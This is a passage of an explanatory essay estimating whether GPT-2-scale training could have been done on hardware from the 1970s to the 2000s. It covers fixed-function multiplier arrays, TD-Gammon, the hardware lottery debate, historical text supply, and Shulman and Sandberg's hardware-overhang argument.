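| Total at peak | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Time for 10²¹ operations | 5,300 years | 440 years | 5.3 years |
| Time with nanochat's methods | 230 years | 19 years | 12 weeks |

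The times assume 30% utilisation. On these figures the array does 1,000 times as much work per dollar as the Cray, but not all of that gain comes from using fixed-function circuits. The Cray calculated with 64-bit floating-point numbers and used the fastest and most expensive parts available. The AP-120B multiplied about as fast as one unit of the array and cost 100 times as much, partly because it included its own control circuits and program memory and partly because it sold in small numbers. The array's price assumes mass production. If each unit cost $2,000, the training run would take 11 months with nanochat's methods and 21 years without them.

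### Memory, wiring and failures

Memory would have been affordable. Moravec's 1975 price of 0.1 cent per bit was a tenth of the price in 1972, and at 16 bits each, GPT-2's weights would have cost:

1.5 billion × 16 × $0.001 = $24 million

The 24 gigabytes of memory needed for training would have cost $192 million in 1975, which is included in the $500 per unit. By Moravec's rule that prices fell tenfold every five years, the same memory would have cost about $50 million in 1978. The 125 Crays came with only about 1 gigabyte in total, so their owner would have had to buy much more.

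Each unit could get by with less memory bandwidth by reusing its weights. Memory chips of the time took 300 to 400 nanoseconds to deliver a number, and the multiplier needed one every 200. Each unit would hold only about 750 weights in its own chips, and it could fetch a weight once and apply it to dozens of words before fetching the next, as Google's TPU does with a batch of requests. This works for training because the machine has plenty of text to process at once. About a tenth of GPT-2's arithmetic multiplies one intermediate result by another instead of by a stored weight, and that part would need separate data paths.

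Whole numbers are a more serious difficulty, because 16 bits would be too coarse for many of the small adjustments made in training. In 2015, researchers at IBM got around this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. They trained small image networks this way with little loss of accuracy. Somebody would have to supply this as another hindsight algorithm, and nobody has tested whether it would have worked for GPT-2 on 1970s circuits.

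The number of parts would have been the builders' biggest problem. If each unit had 30 chips, the array would contain 60 million. Even if each chip averaged one failure every 10 million hours, a good rate for the time, a chip would fail somewhere in the array every ten minutes. The machine would need spare units, constant checking and regular copies of the weights on disk. Electricity would be a minor expense. At 20 watts per unit, plus half as much again for cooling, the array would draw 60 megawatts, which would cost about $16 million a year.

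Experience with large arrays was discouraging. ILLIAC IV, which the University of Illinois designed in the 1960s, was supposed to have 256 processing units and cost $8 million. Its builders delivered 64 units for $31 million, and the machine took years to work reliably. The array described here has about 30,000 times as many units, although each is far simpler. On paper, building GPT-2 in the late 1970s meets the definition of technically feasible, but it would have required the methods of 2026 and an engineering project unlike any of the time.

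The early 1990s are a much safer date. Adaptive Solutions expected eight of its CNAPS chips to process 2.3 billion connections per second in training, or 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At 30% of that speed, about 1,300 eight-chip machines could have done nanochat's computation in three months. Even at a guessed price of $100,000 each, the machines would have cost $130 million. Their 10,400 chips, with 256 kilobytes each, would have held less than 3 gigabytes in total, so they would have needed extra memory, but memory was cheap by then.

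### Backgammon on magnetic cores

Much smaller networks need none of this. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. By one informal estimate, its training took 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, which 1960s technology could have done in about a day.

The amount of arithmetic is about right. The network had 198 inputs and, in one version, 80 units in its middle layer, giving it about 16,000 weights. On each turn the program scored about 20 possible moves at 32,000 operations each, then used about 100,000 more to adjust the weights. A game lasts about 55 turns, so 300,000 games take 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP and 1.5 million games take 6 × 10¹³.

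The estimate assumes that a million FLOP/s cost one dollar in 1970, which is far too low. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer on sale then, cost about $5 million and had a peak speed of 36 million FLOP/s, or about $140,000 per million. Buyers did not get a million FLOP/s for a dollar until about 2000. The claim is also internally inconsistent, since at that price $10,000 of hardware would have finished the computation in about half an hour.

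A second version of the estimate uses magnetic cores, which stored the weights in the MINOS II machine of the early 1960s. If 10,000 cores each changed 10,000 times per second, they would perform 10⁸ operations per second and finish in a little over two days. But this assumes that every weight has its own circuit to calculate its adjustment. MINOS II had a much simpler learning rule that could not train a middle layer. A machine for TD-Gammon would have needed more than twice as many cores, far more electronics around each one, and a computer to calculate the legal moves.

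Nobody needed to build it, because a CDC 7600 running at 30% of its peak speed could have trained TD-Gammon in about three weeks. With the machine's purchase price spread over five years, those three weeks would have cost roughly $60,000. So the conclusion still holds for the largest computers of 1970, even though the price it was based on was too low by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Old computers can run more than they can train

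In December 2024 the software company EXO Labs ran language models on a Windows 98 PC with a 350 MHz Pentium II and 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens per second, and one with 15 million produced about one token per second. The one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 took almost two minutes per token, probably because its weights did not fit in memory and had to be read from disk.

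The two smaller models write simple children's stories. Karpathy trained models of this kind in a few hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Three hours at 30% utilisation comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Pentium II ran the 15-million-parameter model at roughly 30 million operations per second, so training the model at that rate would have taken about 4,000 years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in the training data, so even this tiny model depended on far larger computers.

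The gap is similar in the 1970s. A machine that only ran GPT-2 could have used a thousand of the $500 units. Together they would have cost $500,000 and performed 5 billion multiplications per second, enough for about three tokens per second. Memory for the weights would have cost another $24 million at the 1975 price. Excluding the wiring, a government could have run an already trained GPT-2 for about the price of three Cray-1s, one fortieth of the cost of the training array.

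### Counting the same gain twice

Savings from better algorithms and from custom hardware can be multiplied together only if they don't overlap. The most common mistake is to apply the full saving from custom hardware to an estimate that already assumes GPUs. Special hardware can beat an ordinary processor by a factor of several hundred, as the DES search machine did, but a GPU already gets much of that advantage from its many arithmetic units. Replacing the 16 million gaming cards of 2012 in Epoch AI's estimate with custom chips would not cut the cost by a factor of several hundred.

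Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, gives a better idea of how much custom hardware could have gained. Its ordinary units performed 15.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its *tensor cores*, circuits that only multiply and add small tables of numbers, performed 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, eight times as many. A custom chip in 2012 might have offered a similar gain over the gaming cards, equal to a little over three years of progress at the pace of the fastest computers before 2008. The real gain would be smaller, because faster chips would have spent more of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Custom hardware would change an estimate that starts from the H100 very little, because that chip's quoted speed already relies on tensor cores.

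Cost comparisons can lead to the same mistake. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold reduction. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he credits better chips and better use of them as well as better methods and data. Only the 23-fold reduction in arithmetic would carry over to an old machine. The remaining factor of 26 comes mostly from the H100, which did not exist in 1997.

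## Whether earlier researchers could have found the methods and the data

Ten ASCI Reds could have matched GPT-2 in 1997 with nanochat's methods, but nobody had those methods until decades later. Perhaps computers were too slow for researchers to find them sooner, or perhaps researchers overlooked ideas they could have tested on the machines they had. In the second case, a lucky insight might have brought language models forward by many years.

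### The case that hardware was the limit

MIT FutureTech argues that many of the main ideas existed by the 1960s and that researchers lacked only the computers to run them. In 1948, Claude Shannon showed how to predict the next part of an English text from what came before, which is what language models do. Rosenblatt discussed networks with many layers by 1962. Other ideas came later. IBM created Candide, which learned to translate from Canadian parliamentary records, in 1988, and Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a neural network in 1990. With faster computers, researchers might have found these ideas sooner, because they could have seen which approaches worked, and good results would have attracted more people and money.

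As evidence, MIT FutureTech quotes *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, a 1990 review by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr. They wrote that most researchers simulated neural networks on serial computers, which were so slow that the networks had to stay small. The quotation stops mid-sentence, before they say that small networks had solved some surprisingly difficult problems, such as generating speech and detecting undersea mines with fewer than 150 units.

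Moravec's complaint that AI research stayed at about one MIPS for decades is stronger evidence, because he also describes what happened when computers got faster. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he recalls that Stanford's robot cart took five hours to cover 30 metres in 1980. After 1990, the computers available to research robots went from one MIPS to 10, then 100, then 1,000. At 10 MIPS, robots could map corridors as they drove. By 2000, at 1,000 MIPS, they could build detailed three-dimensional maps of a room.

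Better methods also contributed. In 1992 Moravec's group found ways to make three-dimensional maps with about a hundredth of the computation. At 1,000 MIPS, the improved program handled more than one camera view per second, while the old method would have taken up to 100 seconds per view. The new method would have been equally slow at 10 MIPS, so the better software sped up this task about as much as moving from a 10 MIPS computer to a 1,000 MIPS one.

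### Ideas that could have come sooner

Backpropagation, the backward pass that trains networks with several layers, is the best example of an idea that came late. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, although the paper that made it popular came out in 1986. A 1989 magazine column, *Programming Paradigms*, said that researchers had to discover it three times before it caught on.

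According to Olazaran (1993), neural networks were popular around 1960, but researchers had almost abandoned them by the end of the decade, after a controversy over what perceptrons could do. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't even learn the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on". More layers would solve the problem, but few people believed anyone could train them. Widrow's group at Stanford tried to find a way to do it, failed, and turned to circuits that adjust themselves to clean up a signal.

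The computers of the time could easily have run the missing method on this problem. A network that learns the rule needs only nine weights. Training takes six operations per weight for each example, so one pass through the four examples takes 6 × 9 × 4 = 216 operations, and 5,000 passes take about a million. The IBM 704, on which Rosenblatt first ran his perceptron in 1958, performed roughly 10,000 floating-point operations per second, so it would have finished in a few minutes.

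Researchers could also have trained a computer to read handwritten digits long before LeCun's team did in 1989. The team's training run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 30% of its peak speed, a CDC 7600, a supercomputer from about 1970, would have needed an hour and 40 minutes, or about $200 of machine time if the owner spread the purchase price over five years. A thousand trial runs would have taken ten weeks and cost $200,000. The researchers would have had to persuade the owner of such a machine to lend it.

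Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, later gave four reasons why neural networks had disappointed people for so long. The collections of labelled examples were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had started training from badly chosen weights and used the wrong function to decide how strongly each unit responds. Correcting the last two mistakes didn't require more data or faster computers. The better function replaces negative numbers with zero, which takes less computation than the functions researchers had been using.

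Programmers have had computers as powerful as the Cray-1 for almost half a century, and on their desks since the late 1990s, without creating human-level AI. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* concludes from this that such a computer is probably too weak for anyone to create human-level AI on it by accident. But the same reasoning would have led people in 1980 to conclude that an IBM 704 was too slow for backpropagation.

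The argument that researchers lacked ideas is weaker for the methods behind language models. Researchers introduced attention, which lets a network look back at relevant earlier words, in 2014 and built the transformer around it in 2017. In 2020 they published *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computation. All of these are easier to discover on large computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. Writing in Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind cite a finding that doubling the computation reduces a model's error by only about 5%. A researcher who got a computer twice as fast would barely have noticed the improvement. Reducing the error by about 40% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computation.

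### Why nobody built the machine first

dynomight, whose estimate put GPT-2 on BlueGene/L in 2005, thinks that cheaper computing and new ideas drove each other. The language models of about 2000 weren't very good. As prices fell, researchers could afford to try models that needed more computation, and some gave promising results. More people then joined the field, their ideas improved the results further, and investors paid for bigger computers.

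Neural networks had gone through a similar cycle before. In the summer of 1987, a meeting on them in San Diego attracted almost 2,000 people. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cites the meeting as one reason it commissioned a national study of the field. This interest also led to funding for ETANN and CNAPS, but it faded in the 1990s.

A government could in principle have skipped the cycle and bought the computers at once, as the United States did with its Moon rockets. But engineers in 1961 understood the physics of getting to the Moon, whereas in 2000, according to dynomight, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. Few officials would have approved $12 billion for 235 ASCI Reds with so little known.

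dynomight also imagines a civilisation that collapses, returns to the technology of 2005 after a thousand years and remembers one fact about language models: 10²¹ operations on a huge amount of text are enough to make a useful one. Would its people wait for the cheaper computers of 2018? dynomight thinks they would probably build one sooner than we did. That seems right. They would still have to find the method, but they would know that the search was worth paying for.

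### The cost of the search

Finding a method takes many training runs, and most of them fail or bring only a small improvement. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported results for about 20 versions of its model. The standard version took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. The table shows how long the same work would have taken on older machines at 30% utilisation.

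| Computer | Price | One run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | $50 million | 71 days | almost 4 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | $100 million | 8 hours | 1 week |
| Eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, 2017 | about $130,000 | 12 hours | 10 days |

Nobody in 2005 could have known that this design was worth a week on BlueGene/L when hundreds of others were not. Giving a thousand ideas 20 runs of this size each would have kept BlueGene/L, then the fastest computer in the world, busy for 19 years. By 2017, a thousand research groups could each test their own idea on their own GPUs.

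The effect on a date depends on how many trials the search takes and how large they are. If it takes *n* trials, each using a fraction *f* of the computation in the final run, the whole project needs

1 + *n* × *f*

times as much computation as the final run alone. With 1,000 trials at 1% each, that is 11 times as much. When the fastest computers were becoming ten times as fast every 3.7 years, waiting for an 11-fold improvement would have taken about four years. With 100,000 trials, the factor is about 1,000 and the wait is 11 years. Nobody knows the right number of trials for GPT-2. Researchers also need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, so a team with unlimited money might not have been much faster.

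In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one. If it depended on the typical one, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation became powerful enough. If 125 of them had computers eight times as powerful, they could do it in year 17, and ten with supercomputers could do it in year 14. But Moravec thought many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he didn't think ten people could try enough things in that time.

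Hanson replied that the model also had to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. The transformer example supports Moravec's doubts about supercomputers. BlueGene/L could have run such an experiment in 2005, but researchers have very few chances to discover a method that only one machine in the world can test.

### Why fixed circuits make the search harder

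A designer has to choose a method before building a fixed-function machine for it, so the search for a method has to take place on something else. Hooker reports that developing a new generation of chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. If the inventors of the transformer had needed a new chip for each of their 20 versions, developing the chips one after another would have taken 40 to 60 years and cost $600 million to $1.6 billion. They could have developed all 20 at once, but then they couldn't have used the results from one version to design another.

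The loss is smaller if the machine fixes only the basic arithmetic. Older networks and transformers both spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, so researchers could have tried either on an array of multipliers with changeable connections. An array wired only for GPT-2 would have been useless for such experiments. The hypothetical array of the late 1970s would also have been very risky to build for anyone who didn't already know the later algorithm. If 16-bit integers had turned out not to be precise enough, its owner would have had to replace two million multipliers.

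Reprogrammable chips, such as FPGAs, avoid some of the risk. In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, the systems architect who joined Moravec's discussion, guessed that a $20 chip of this kind could do the work of one Deep Blue chip, and that its owner could later give it another task. His guess was optimistic, because an FPGA needs much more space than a fixed-function chip for the same circuit. Researchers also couldn't have bought an FPGA before 1985, when Xilinx sold the first one.

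Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose treating an AI chip as too specialised if it can't adapt to new methods. They cite YouTube's video chip as a sensible compromise, since its designers used fixed circuits only for the parts of the work that require a lot of computation and rarely change.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker's *hardware lottery* is the idea that a method can succeed because it suits the available computers and software, even if other methods are better. Neural networks are her main example of a method held back by unsuitable hardware. They need many multiplications done at once, but researchers had processors that did one operation at a time. She thinks this delayed the field by decades. The neural chips of the 1980s and 1990s didn't solve the problem, because each new chip was expensive to develop and there were few buyers. Meanwhile, AI laboratories bought Lisp machines, which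 were good at manipulating symbols and so suited the rival symbolic approach to AI.

The change in 2012 fits her account. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that Google was then training networks on tens of thousands of processor cores, while researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs. Nvidia had made those chips for games and then made them programmable enough for science, so AI researchers benefited from development that other customers had paid for.

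Hooker thinks AI chips have made the problem worse for new ideas. One of her examples is *capsule networks*, which group units together to represent how an object's parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers concentrated on multiplying tables of numbers. This shows that the chips discourage certain experiments, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware that suited them better. Finding out would be expensive, which is part of her complaint and also makes the complaint hard to test.

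Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, replies that the winning methods aren't arbitrary. He argues that brains and artificial networks use the same basic principles of learning and look different because each has adapted to its hardware. Nearly all research before 2012 ran on ordinary processors, yet the field moved to GPUs once researchers saw how well these ran neural networks. If the available hardware alone had determined which methods won, neural networks should have lost. Beren says he is stating his case more strongly than he believes it. He also concedes that brain-like hardware could support a line of methods that researchers have hardly explored, which is close to Hooker's point.

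*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware by preparing methods for machines that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build those machines. Google's TPU shows that this can work, but Google built it only after neural networks had become useful enough to fill data centres, and no company had such a use for them in 1970.

Both sides may be right about different periods. The wait for a cheap parallel chip can explain a delay of years, but unsuitable hardware can't explain why so few people tried backpropagation before the 1980s, since a small test would have taken only minutes.

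### How much text there was

GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of text from roughly 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Nobody counted all the world's digital text in earlier decades, but some collections that researchers used give an idea of the scale. Where only the number of words is known, sizes are calculated at six bytes per word.

| Collection | Approximate size | Compared with GPT-2's text |
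|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus, a standard English collection in 1975 | 1 million words (6 megabytes) | 1/7,000 |
| Canadian parliamentary records, English half, about 1990 | 100 million words (0.6 gigabytes) | 1/70 |
| Text for the first TREC search contest, 1992 | 2 gigabytes | 1/20 |
| Web pages that Google used for published word counts, 2006 | 1 trillion words (6,000 gigabytes) | 150 times |

Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* says the missing ingredient in 1989 was data, which the internet later supplied. Researchers then had little text, but companies had more. Three years of the *Wall Street Journal* came to about 40 million words, or 80 megabytes per year. At that rate, fifty newspapers would have produced 40 gigabytes in ten years. By 1990, commercial archives that sold searches of hundreds of publications may well have held that much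 in total.

In 1975, most of the text would have been on paper, but typists could have copied it. Forty gigabytes is about 67,000 books. A typist working at 60 words per minute for 1,800 hours a year produces about 39 megabytes, so roughly a thousand typists could have finished in a year. The text would have fitted on about a thousand reels of magnetic tape. At $10,000 each (a guess), the typists would have cost $10 million, or perhaps $30 million with checking and management. That would have been a minor expense for a government already spending $1 billion on a multiplier array.

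MIT FutureTech is right that text on the scale of the internet depended on cheap computers, because billions of people wrote it on them. This matters for the larger target of 10²⁶ FLOP. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that target implies a model with about 900 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 72,000 gigabytes of text. Typing that much text from books would take 1.8 million typists one year and require about 120 million books, nearly as many as people have ever published.

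By 2005, the web had enough text to train GPT-2, although a reader of dynomight's post doubted it. Google said in late 2004 that it had indexed 8 billion pages, a thousand times as many as GPT-2 learned from. Choosing good pages would have been harder. GPT-2's developers used pages linked from Reddit, which opened only in 2005, so an earlier developer would have needed another filter, such as the links in edited web directories. Even 2012 was early for the larger model. The public web archive Common Crawl then held about 3.8 billion pages. At GPT-2's average of 5 kilobytes per page, that is 19,000 gigabytes, a quarter of what the model would need.

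### If the software comes last

If missing ideas held AI back while computers kept improving, the computers available when somebody found the right program might be far more powerful than it needed. In 2010 the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out what might follow from this.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg start from an argument they attribute to Moravec and others that cheap computers will soon exceed the brain's power, that the software will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the claim about software, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg takes this objection seriously, noting that computers had become a billion times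 as powerful since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI. He suggests that the necessary insights come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

Shulman and Sandberg conclude that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and more copies will have to wait for more computers. If software is the limit, the developers will have computing power to spare, a *hardware overhang*, and can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the largest computer of 2008 could have run one human-level program, and the largest of 2022 could have run a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected human-level AI to arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late, which would leave little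 time to make the systems safe. Salamon (2011) similarly warned that the first human-level AI might run far faster than a person.

The distinction is less sharp if researchers need powerful computers to find the software. Each increase in computing power then leads to new methods, so a large overhang has little time to build up. Language models have followed this pattern so far, improving step by step as their developers bought more computing power.

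Training creates an overhang even when hardware is the limit. If a group of computers performs 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, it runs at about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Producing one token with the 900-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP, so the same computers could produce about 7 million tokens per second. That is enough for 140,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, assuming the computers run as efficiently as in training. In their gradual case, Shulman and Sandberg assumed that developers would have little computing power left for extra copies.

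However, having many copies might not cause sudden progress. If 10,000 human researchers can't do ten years of work in one, 140,000 artificial ones may not be able to either. Copies that think faster would shorten the time between experiments, but they would still have to wait for each training run to finish.
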